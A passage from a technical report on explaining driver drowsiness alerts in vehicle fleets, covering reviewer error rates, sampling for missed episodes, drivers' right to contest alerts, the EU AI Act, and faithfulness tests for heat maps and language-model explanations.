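So the explanations help if dismissing a real alert is more than 1.25 times as bad as accepting a false one. It surely is when the reviewer is deciding whether to phone the van driver at two in the morning, because a false alert leads to a short conversation and a dismissed real one could lead to a death. For a disciplinary record, accepting a false alert may be worse, since the driver could lose their job. A fleet should therefore not use the night reviewer's click for both decisions. The reviewer can decide quickly whether to call, and a different person can look again, with more time and a stricter standard, before anything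 goes on the driver's record.

The effect of explanations also depends on the share of alerts that are false. In the earlier example of 65 warnings, about three in four were false. If reviewers accepted and rejected alerts at the same rates in a queue of 1,000 with 750 false alerts, explanations would cut correct decisions from about 688 to 583. A display that a vendor tested on mostly real alerts could do much worse in a fleet where most alerts are false.

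The fleet can test this by mixing alerts of known cause into the queue and reporting the two error rates separately. With 200 false alerts in each condition, a rise from 40% to 55% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25 percentage points. That interval assumes independent decisions, so the actual uncertainty would be larger in a trial with only three or four reviewers.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, distinguishes measures that teach people about the AI's reliability from measures that make them weigh the evidence themselves. Hiding the label until the reviewer has judged the clip is one way to make them weigh the evidence. Mishra and colleagues note that such measures reduce over-reliance but take more effort, so a fleet might reserve them for the second review. However, if every clip in the queue comes from an alert, the reviewer knows what the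 system concluded even with the label hidden.

### Drowsiness that never reaches the queue

People who review only the system's warnings can't see the drowsy driving it misses. Suppose the earlier example is scaled up to 100,000 ten-minute stretches of driving, about a month's work for a large fleet. The system gives 1,600 correct warnings and 4,900 false ones, and it misses 400 drowsy stretches, so its sensitivity is 80%. Suppose a second fleet has more drowsy drivers and a worse system, which gives the same numbers of correct and false warnings but misses 4,000 drowsy stretches. Its sensitivity is 29%. Reviewers would confirm about a quarter of the warnings in each fleet and see no difference between the systems. The results differ only in how many of the roughly 93,500 stretches without a warning were drowsy.

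The repair is to look at some of those stretches. Suppose the first fleet samples 1,000 of them, which is 167 hours of video. It takes 700 from the 9,350 silent stretches after midnight and 300 from the other 84,150. Reviewers find 22 missed episodes at night and none by day. Each sampled night stretch stands for 9,350 ÷ 700, or about 13.4, so the estimate is:

night misses = 22 × 13.4 ≈ 294

Ignoring the weights would be a serious mistake, because treating the sample as an ordinary 1,000 stretches gives 22 ÷ 1,000 × 93,500, or 2,057 misses, which is seven times too many. The 300 daytime stretches contained no misses, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which would add another 842 misses. The system's sensitivity could therefore be between 58% and 84%, even without counting the uncertainty in the night figure. More daytime clips over the following months would narrow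 this range.

The fleet should put the silent clips into the same queue as the alerts, with no labels. Reviewers then can't infer the system's output from a clip's arrival, and they also find drowsiness that the system missed. At least two people should rate each silent clip, because a sleepy driver doesn't always look sleepy.

All this requires video from times when nothing happened. As Seeing Machines describes it, Guardian doesn't record such video. A fleet would need the drivers' agreement, a lawful basis for the recording, and a device that can also save clips at random times.

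The driver can catch one kind of silent failure at once if the system shows what it can see. In *Get home safely with Guardian*, Seeing Machines tells drivers that Guardian doesn't protect them if the sensor can't track their face. An experiment on automated driving supports displaying such limits as they arise. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a simulator and had the automation fail without warning six times for each. Some drivers saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, so they could tell it had missed a pedestrian if there was no box. Others saw the car's planned path, both displays or neither. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, while the planned path raised their trust most. An "eyes not visible" light is much simpler than boxes on a windscreen, so the result only hints that the light would work.

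### Drivers' trust and their ability to contest

For *Understanding drivers’ perspectives on the use of driver monitoring systems*, Coyne, Hanlon and colleagues (2024) held three focus groups with 17 drivers in Galway, Ireland. The drivers watched a two-minute video about driver monitoring and automated driving, then discussed both. One liked the idea of an external warning because she tends to keep driving when she is tired and half an hour from home. Others doubted that the systems would be reliable or secure, and feared that companies would sell their data or use it against them. None of the participants had used a driver monitoring system or drove for a living, so the study can't show how fleet drivers feel about real alerts.

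Fleet drivers have more reason to worry, because errors accumulate in particular people's records. Suppose the queue of 1,000 alerts came from 100 drivers with equal numbers of real alerts, and half the 200 false alerts came from five drivers whose eyelids the system misreads. Each of those five gets 20 false alerts, and reviewers with explanations accept 55% of them, or 11. With about 8 confirmed real alerts as well, each of the five has 19 alerts on record, while every other driver has 8 or 9. The five therefore look more than twice as fatigued as their colleagues, although they are no more tired.

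A manager who sees only the alert totals will coach or discipline the wrong people. Comparing drivers' alerts per 100 hours at the same time of day helps account for some drivers working more nights, but it doesn't show when the system has misread a driver's eyelids. Someone has to watch the clips to find those errors, and the driver has the best reason to do it.

A driver can contest an alert only if the fleet has kept the evidence and shares it. That evidence should include the marked clip, the PERCLOS value and limit, the conditions in which the system is known to work poorly, and the reviewer's decision. The driver should be able to add facts the camera couldn't record, such as a delivery screen that kept prompting for an answer. A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first decision should then judge the clip. If this reviewer finds a misreading, the fleet should correct the record, look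 for the same fault in that driver's earlier alerts and send the case to the supplier. The supplier should see the case because a fault that affects one driver's eyes probably affects other people's too, as in the complaints about small eyes from drivers in China.

A low number of disputes is weak evidence that the alerts are accurate if drivers think that complaining will mark them as difficult.

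### What the EU AI Act adds

Khana, Shariff and colleagues argue in *From Review to Design* (2026) that the EU's data protection law and its AI Act offer useful guidance but aren't specific enough for sensing inside a cabin. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is particularly hard to apply here because the same camera may fall under very different rules depending on who uses its output and for what.

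When driver monitoring is a safety component of an approved vehicle, most of the Act doesn't apply to it. Section B of Annex I lists the EU's vehicle approval laws, including the regulation that makes drowsiness and distraction warnings compulsory, and Article 2(2) applies only a few of the Act's provisions to high-risk AI in products under those laws. The duties on human oversight don't bind the carmaker directly, but the Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

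Annex III classes AI as high-risk if its intended purpose is to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to inform decisions on promotion or dismissal. A portal that ranks drivers by fatigue events and sends the worst for coaching is probably high-risk under this rule, while a camera that only sounds a chime in the cab probably isn't. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, and ranking drivers by their behaviour looks very much like profiling.

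It is less clear what happens when a fleet uses data from an approved in-vehicle system to evaluate staff. The most natural reading is that the fleet's software, if it is AI at all, is a separate AI system with its own purpose. This situation may be rare because EU vehicle law bars sharing data from the compulsory systems with third parties, as Coyne and colleagues note. Review centres would therefore normally need separate add-on cameras.

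*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as monitoring workers, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also made other changes, so a fleet should work from the consolidated text.

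Once the duties apply, Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell workers before using such a system on them.

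Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of false alerts that reviewers must catch. A supplier could add a paragraph of explanation to every alert and point to it as an aid to interpretation, even if reviewers then accept more false alerts than before. A trial like the one with 1,000 alerts would be much better evidence of effective oversight than an explanation on the screen.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but not of each output of the system. It applies when an employer bases a decision on an Annex III system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A dismissal based on 19 confirmed fatigue events would qualify, but a chime in the van wouldn't. Most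 of the postponed duties are in a different chapter from Article 86, but the article depends on that chapter's definition of high-risk. Employers should therefore check the dates in the amended Article 113 before assuming that this right is postponed too.

A useful answer to a dismissed driver would state that the system counted 19 events, that reviewers confirmed them from one-minute clips, that the manager treated 15 as the limit, and what else the manager considered. A heat map wouldn't satisfy Article 86. The article doesn't expressly require disclosing that the system often misreads eyelids like the driver's, but doing so would make the answer more useful.

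The Act also separates fatigue from emotion. Article 5 has banned AI that infers emotions in the workplace since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue from emotion recognition, and gives as an example systems that detect tiredness in professional drivers to prevent accidents. A drowsiness camera therefore falls outside the ban. If a supplier adds "angry" or "frustrated" to the same camera's output, the ban applies unless the supplier can show that the label serves safety. Caballero García-Alcaide and colleagues built one network for drowsiness and another for emotion, so the two functions can easily end up in one product. A fleet that buys such a product should find out which labels the supplier can switch off, and whether the emotion scores still reach the portal when they aren't displayed.

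## Choosing between a faithful explanation and a usable one

Although an employer has weeks to explain a dismissal, a driver on the move has only a second or two to read a warning. A complete explanation won't fit in that time, so someone has to decide what to leave out, and a bad choice can make a true explanation misleading.

### Where the conflict comes from

Drivers have little time to read an explanation on a dashboard. *Where, What, Why* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 69,980 driving moments with written reasons for where drivers look. These reasons were not meant for a dashboard, but their length illustrates the problem. They average 24 words, which take about six seconds to read at four words a second. The EU distraction rule requires a warning after 3.5 seconds of looking down at 50 km/h or more, so a driver who read such a text on a low-mounted screen could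 set off another alarm.

The usual way to make an explanation more usable is to shorten its list of causes, but this misleads readers if the warning depended on a cause that was dropped. Putting measurements into words also loses detail. "Eyes closing" could describe a PERCLOS of 13% or 40%, or six seconds of looking down that the classifier labelled as closure.

Heat maps lose detail through smoothing, which makes scattered dots easier to read. Suppose a map divides part of a face into five strips, and only the spectacle rim affected the score:

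| | Forehead | Eyebrow | Rim | Eyelid | Cheek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before smoothing | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| After averaging each strip with its neighbours | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The smoothed map gives the eyelid as much weight as the rim, although the eyelid had no effect.

Tuning explanations towards what people expect is more worrying because it can hide a fault. A supplier could penalise a classifier during training whenever its heat map strays from the eyelid. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this kind of training on artificial images of clothing pasted onto photographs. They planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually matched the right answer. The penalty raised the share of the heat map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcuts no longer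 matched the answer, it improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average.

Training the model on images of the clothing with the background removed improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. This worked best against shortcuts that the researchers could cut out of the image, and less well against a colour cast over the whole image. In one setting, a combined method made the model rely more on the clothing and made the maps look much better, but the maps became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps' emphasis on the clothing had increased more than the model's reliance on it. The images were synthetic, but the results suggest that a team whose classifier misreads eyes behind dark rims should change the training images before trying to correct the maps.

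Faithfulness and plausibility conflict when the model and the person rely on different things. A faithful map will look right if the classifier uses the eyelid, but it should look wrong if the classifier uses the rim, and the engineer needs to see that. Time is still short even when the model's reasons are sensible.

### What "eyes closed" leaves out

In the invented model whose Shapley values hid an interaction, high PERCLOS alone scores 0.50, a lowered head alone scores 0.20 and both together score 0.90. Suppose the model warns above 0.60. PERCLOS has the larger Shapley value, so a message with room for one cause would read "eyes closed", even though eye closure alone, at 0.50, would not have triggered the warning.

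Two extra runs of the model can check any such message. One keeps only the named signs and sets the rest to an alert driver's values. The other sets the named signs to those values and keeps the rest.

| Message | Score with only the named signs | Score without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eyes closed | 0.50, no warning | 0.20, no warning |
| Head down | 0.20, no warning | 0.50, no warning |
| Eyes closed and head down | 0.90, warning | 0.10, no warning |

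The warning required both signs. The short message does the driver little harm, since his eyes were closing and he should stop. But a fleet manager who reads "eyes closed" on fifty alerts may conclude that the system warns whenever a driver's eyes keep closing. If another driver dozes with his head against the headrest, the score stays at 0.50 and no warning sounds. The manager may take the silence as evidence that that driver was awake.

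Software can prevent this by trying each sign alone, then each pair, and displaying the shortest combination that keeps the score above the limit. Five signs give only 32 combinations, few enough for the vehicle's computer to handle. In the van, the message would be "eyes closing, head down". If no pair is enough, the display can show "signs of drowsiness" without naming a cause. As with Shapley values, the result depends on the reference values chosen to represent an alert driver.

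### Studies that measured both sides

The following studies compare faithfulness with plausibility or with something close to usability. None of them used a driver monitoring model, so applying their findings to driver monitoring is an extrapolation.

In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adjusted the explanation maps without changing the models. Their method, HAG-XAI, has eight adjustable numbers that control how it weights and smooths a network's internal signals. They chose the values that made the maps most similar to records of where people looked. They tested this on two networks that classify everyday images and two that find objects in driving scenes. For the driving scenes, 49 people searched one set of 160 images for vehicles while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and 27 people searched another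 set.

On the image classifiers, the maps became more like human gaze but slightly less faithful on most measures. On the object detectors, both properties improved, with one exception. The table compares the full method with a version without any of its adjustments. In this study, higher scores are better on both the deletion and insertion tests.

| Detector | Version | Correlation with gaze | Deletion | Insertion |
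| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO-v5s | Unadjusted | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| YOLO-v5s | Full method | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Faster R-CNN | Unadjusted | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Faster R-CNN | Full method | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the worse deletion score for Faster R-CNN to its fragmented maps, which can distort the test. They may be right, but a team that ran only the deletion test would have concluded that the method made these maps less faithful.

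Smoothing alone raised the YOLO-v5s correlation to 0.67 and improved both faithfulness scores, so it doesn't always reduce faithfulness. It probably helps when the raw map is a scatter of dots on a car, and does harm when an eyelid and a spectacle rim are a few pixels apart. The standard maps for these detectors also left unusual room for improvement, since people's gaze maps were often more faithful to the detectors, even though those people knew nothing about the models.

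An eye-state classifier resembles the study's image classifiers, for which more plausible explanations were somewhat less faithful. The step that finds the driver's face resembles the study's object detectors. The study measured plausibility by how closely the explanation maps matched human gaze, and nobody used the maps to carry out a task.

Both properties also improved in a study of driving models. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) explained three networks that judge whether a car can accelerate, steer left or steer right. One method scored whole objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians, by masking each one and measuring the change in the output. Three others scored single pixels. On a masking test where lower scores are better, the object method scored 30.9, 40.0 and 33.4 for the three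 networks, while the best pixel method for each network scored 32.0, 42.2 and 38.6.

Five licensed drivers then gave the object maps average ratings of 3.52 to 4.20 out of 5, while no pixel method averaged more than 3.43. In a second task, they saw only the parts of each image that a map ranked highest and judged which actions were possible. With object maps, their answers agreed slightly better with those for the whole image, by 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points over the best pixel method. This task is closer to real use than a rating is, but it tests whether a map shows what a human driver needs, while a reviewer needs to know whether the model made a mistake.

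Zhang and colleagues point out that their faithfulness test resembles the object method, since both mask important areas and look for a change. The object method could still suit driver monitoring. An engineer could score the eyelid, rim, lens reflection and cheek as whole parts, which people find easier to discuss than pixels. Four parts give 16 combinations, and the fastest eye-state model in Florez-Zela's benchmark could process all 16 in about a tenth of a second.

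The bridge-inspection study by Samsami and Nassar (2026), *Faithful but Not Plausible?*, reports a conflict. They trained three small networks to detect cracks in photographs of bridge decks and compared four explanation methods. One professional engineer rated 71 maps from 1 (misses the crack) to 3 (captures it fully), without knowing which network or method had produced them. Here are the results for the two convolutional networks, with faithfulness measured as the insertion area minus the deletion area:

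| Method | ResNet-18 faithfulness | ResNet-18 rating | MobileNetV3 faithfulness | MobileNetV3 rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score-CAM | 0.597 | 2.80 | 0.480 | 2.50 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.580 | 2.71 | 0.417 | 2.78 |
| SHAP | 0.490 | 1.25 | 0.526 | 1.00 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.359 | 2.60 | 0.206 | 2.43 |

On MobileNetV3, SHAP was the most faithful method but got the lowest rating, because it marked scattered pixels that didn't look like a crack. On ResNet-18, Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ beat SHAP on both faithfulness and rating, so an engineer choosing among those three would not have had to give up one for the other. On the third network, a transformer, every method tested had a negative faithfulness score and an average rating of 1.40 or less.

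Each rating in the table averages only five to nine maps. The engineer also saw only cracks that the networks had found, and the two convolutional networks missed 35% and 40% of cracks. Samsami and Nassar recommend adding expert ratings to validation. Such ratings would help identify unreadable maps but wouldn't show whether a map helps an inspector catch an error. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* that a plausible map can accompany a wrong prediction.

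Research on text gives similarly mixed results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares three ways of highlighting the words behind a decision. The method that did best on most properties still had a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human highlights. In other experiments in the paper, more faithful explanations were also less redundant, and people generally found them more helpful. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes training language models to give explanations more consistent with their decisions. Average plausibility barely changed, from 2.92 to 2.88 out of 3, although only three graduate students rated it. A team should therefore look for an explanation that is both more faithful and more usable before accepting a less faithful one.

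### Explanations written by language models

A vision-language model takes images and writes text about them, so it could add a readable sentence to every clip in a fleet's queue. *Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model* tests something similar. The researchers trained a model on 80 examples to describe where a driver's gaze had moved and why that place might matter. GPT-4o drafted the descriptions in the examples, and experts corrected them.

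Two experts then rated 30 test cases from 1 to 5 without knowing which version of the model had written each text. The untrained model averaged 1.25, a version that had seen a sample answer averaged 2.83, and the trained model averaged 3.27. Most of the improvement came with the sample answer, which mainly showed the model what form the text should take. The experts compared each text with a corrected reference description, so the ratings measure agreement with an expert's reading of the driver's gaze. The study did not measure task performance or include a monitoring system whose output the text could explain.

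A vision-language model given only the clip can try to explain what the driver did ("he looked down because the delivery screen lit up"), but any explanation it gives of the monitoring model's score ("the score rose because PERCLOS reached 15%") is a guess.

For example, the two invented models with identical Shapley values both score the van's minute at 0.90, so a language model that receives the clip and the score has no basis for describing them differently. But "Eye closure was enough to trigger the warning" would be true of the model that scores eye closure alone at 0.65 and false of the one that scores it at 0.50.

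A well-written guess at a classifier's reasons can mislead people. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models that explain their own answers, cites evidence that people often find these explanations persuasive even when the answers are wrong. One alternative is to train the model that writes the explanations to follow the classifier's behaviour, as in *CAuSE* (2025). The resulting explanations may match human ones less well, because the classifier may not reason as people do, so a poor match is only weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

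The direct test of a stated cause is to change it and see whether the output changes. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes earlier work that compared a model's account of which input it relied on with its behaviour when researchers removed or restored that input. The dementia study also splits each text into single claims before checking them. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), on AI-generated research ideas, proposes checking both that removing a cited cause weakens the result and that the cause alone nearly restores it. For the van, the test could go as follows:

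1. Split the text into claims and set aside those about the driver.
2. Edit the clip so that the eyes stay open and the head stays down, then run the monitoring model again. The score falls from 0.90 to 0.20, so eye closure was needed.
3. Restore the eye closure and raise the head. The score is 0.50, so eye closure wasn't enough.
4. Make an equally large edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing the jacket. The score should hardly move.
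5. Connect the writer to a second monitoring model that is known to rely on different signs, and use the same clip. If the text stays the same, it isn't reporting the monitoring model's reasons.

The engineer has to rerun the monitoring model in these steps, because asking the language model what would have happened only produces more text to check.

A writer can also pass step 2 by luck. If eye closure was needed in 90% of alerts, a display that always showed "eyes closed" would pass in 90% of them. The team should therefore report results separately for the other 10%, where the writer has to name something else.

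A message for drivers must also be tested for its effect on them. Vinnova's *Impairment-Aware Intelligent Mobility System (I-AIMS)* (2024) summarises a project that combined Smart Eye's driver monitoring system with a language model and tested the feedback on 30 people in simulated driving. The effects depended on the type of feedback, whether the car was driving itself, visibility and how close the hazard was. A message that works at a standstill may therefore fail on a dark motorway. The summary gives no results on faithfulness.

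### Interpretable models instead of explanations

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* proposes avoiding the conflict by using interpretable models instead. Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model and nobody would need the original. She also argues that simple models often predict as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful measurements.

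Her argument about faithfulness is strongest against explanations that stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "with two fewer slow closures there would have been no warning", can be exactly true even though it is incomplete.

Her argument about accuracy applies well to the last step of drowsiness detection, which combines a handful of named indicators. A team could replace a learned model with a rule such as "warn if PERCLOS is above 12% and the head is down, or if PERCLOS is above 20%". Anyone can see from this rule that the two signs interact. The argument is harder to apply to the camera image, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. A team could measure the lid gap instead of classifying the eye, but thick glasses frames can shift that measurement too.

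One reply to Rudin is that people can misuse a model they understand. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its outputs but worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

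A simple model may also miss more drowsy drivers. If it catches 78% of drowsy episodes and a complex one catches 80%, the simple model misses 20 more in every 1,000 episodes. A team should compare both models on the same unseen drivers at the same false-alarm rate, and choose the simple one unless it is clearly worse.

### Linked records, stated omissions and withheld explanations

A short message does less harm if it links to a full record. The system can give each warning an event number, which the reviewer uses to open the marked clip, the indicators and the score for each combination of signs. The system should save these when it warns, since a later rerun may give a different score. Some readers will never open the record, so the message also has to be acceptable on its own.

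Stating what the message omits takes little space. A reviewer who reads "Eyes closing + 1 other sign" knows to look for another sign, and her screen can also show "eye closure alone: 0.50, limit 0.60".

Sometimes no explanation passes its test. Suppose a single network turns video directly into a score, and its heat maps do no better than random rankings. The review screen should show the clip, the label and "no tested explanation available". The reviewer can still judge from the clip whether the driver looks sleepy, but she can't tell why the model gave the label. A fleet that needs to know why should buy a different system.

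Suppliers could withhold explanations to hide weak ones, so they should report how often they withhold them and for which drivers. If 5% of all alerts lack an explanation but 40% of alerts for drivers with thick-framed glasses do, the engineer knows which group to investigate. Reviewers may also learn to dismiss every unexplained alert, including the real ones. The fleet can check for this using its test alerts, whose causes are known, by comparing how often reviewers dismiss real ones with and without an explanation.

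### Minimum standards for four uses

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the view that faithfulness comes in degrees, so a check measures how faithful an explanation is. A team therefore has to decide how faithful an explanation must be for each use. The limits below are suggestions, and no regulation sets them.

For alert review, the suggested minimum is that the named signs are enough to trigger the warning in at least 95% of alerts. As in the glasses example, 59 passes out of 59 would support that figure with 95% confidence if the team draws the alerts at random and each comes from a different driver.

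By these standards, the van's dashboard can show "eyes closed" alone, because the warning would not have sounded without eye closure. The reviewer's screen must also show that the driver's head was lowered.

| Use | Minimum faithfulness | Time limit | Acceptable simplification | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release decision | A controlled change confirms every cause that the safety argument relies on; heat maps beat random rankings with at least two fills | Days or weeks | Reporting closely related measures as one group, but not hiding interactions or weak results for particular drivers | Change each cause on people who weren't in the training data and calculate one result per person |
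| Alert review | Displayed values match those the system used; the named signs are enough to trigger the warning in at least 95% of alerts | 30 seconds | Leaving out signs that weren't needed, and stating how many | Reset all the other signs and rerun the model; run a timed trial on alerts of known cause and report errors on real and false alerts separately |
| In-vehicle message | The named sign was either needed for the warning or enough to trigger it; otherwise the message names no cause | 1 to 2 seconds | One sign and no numbers | Rerun the model with the sign removed and with only that sign; in a simulator, measure how long drivers look at the message and whether they decide to stop |
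| Incident report | A replay reproduces the logged score within a stated tolerance; a further run confirms each stated cause, and the report marks the rest as unknown | Months | A plain-language summary in which every claim refers to an entry in the record | Replay the event, change each stated cause, and have a second investigator repeat the work from the record |
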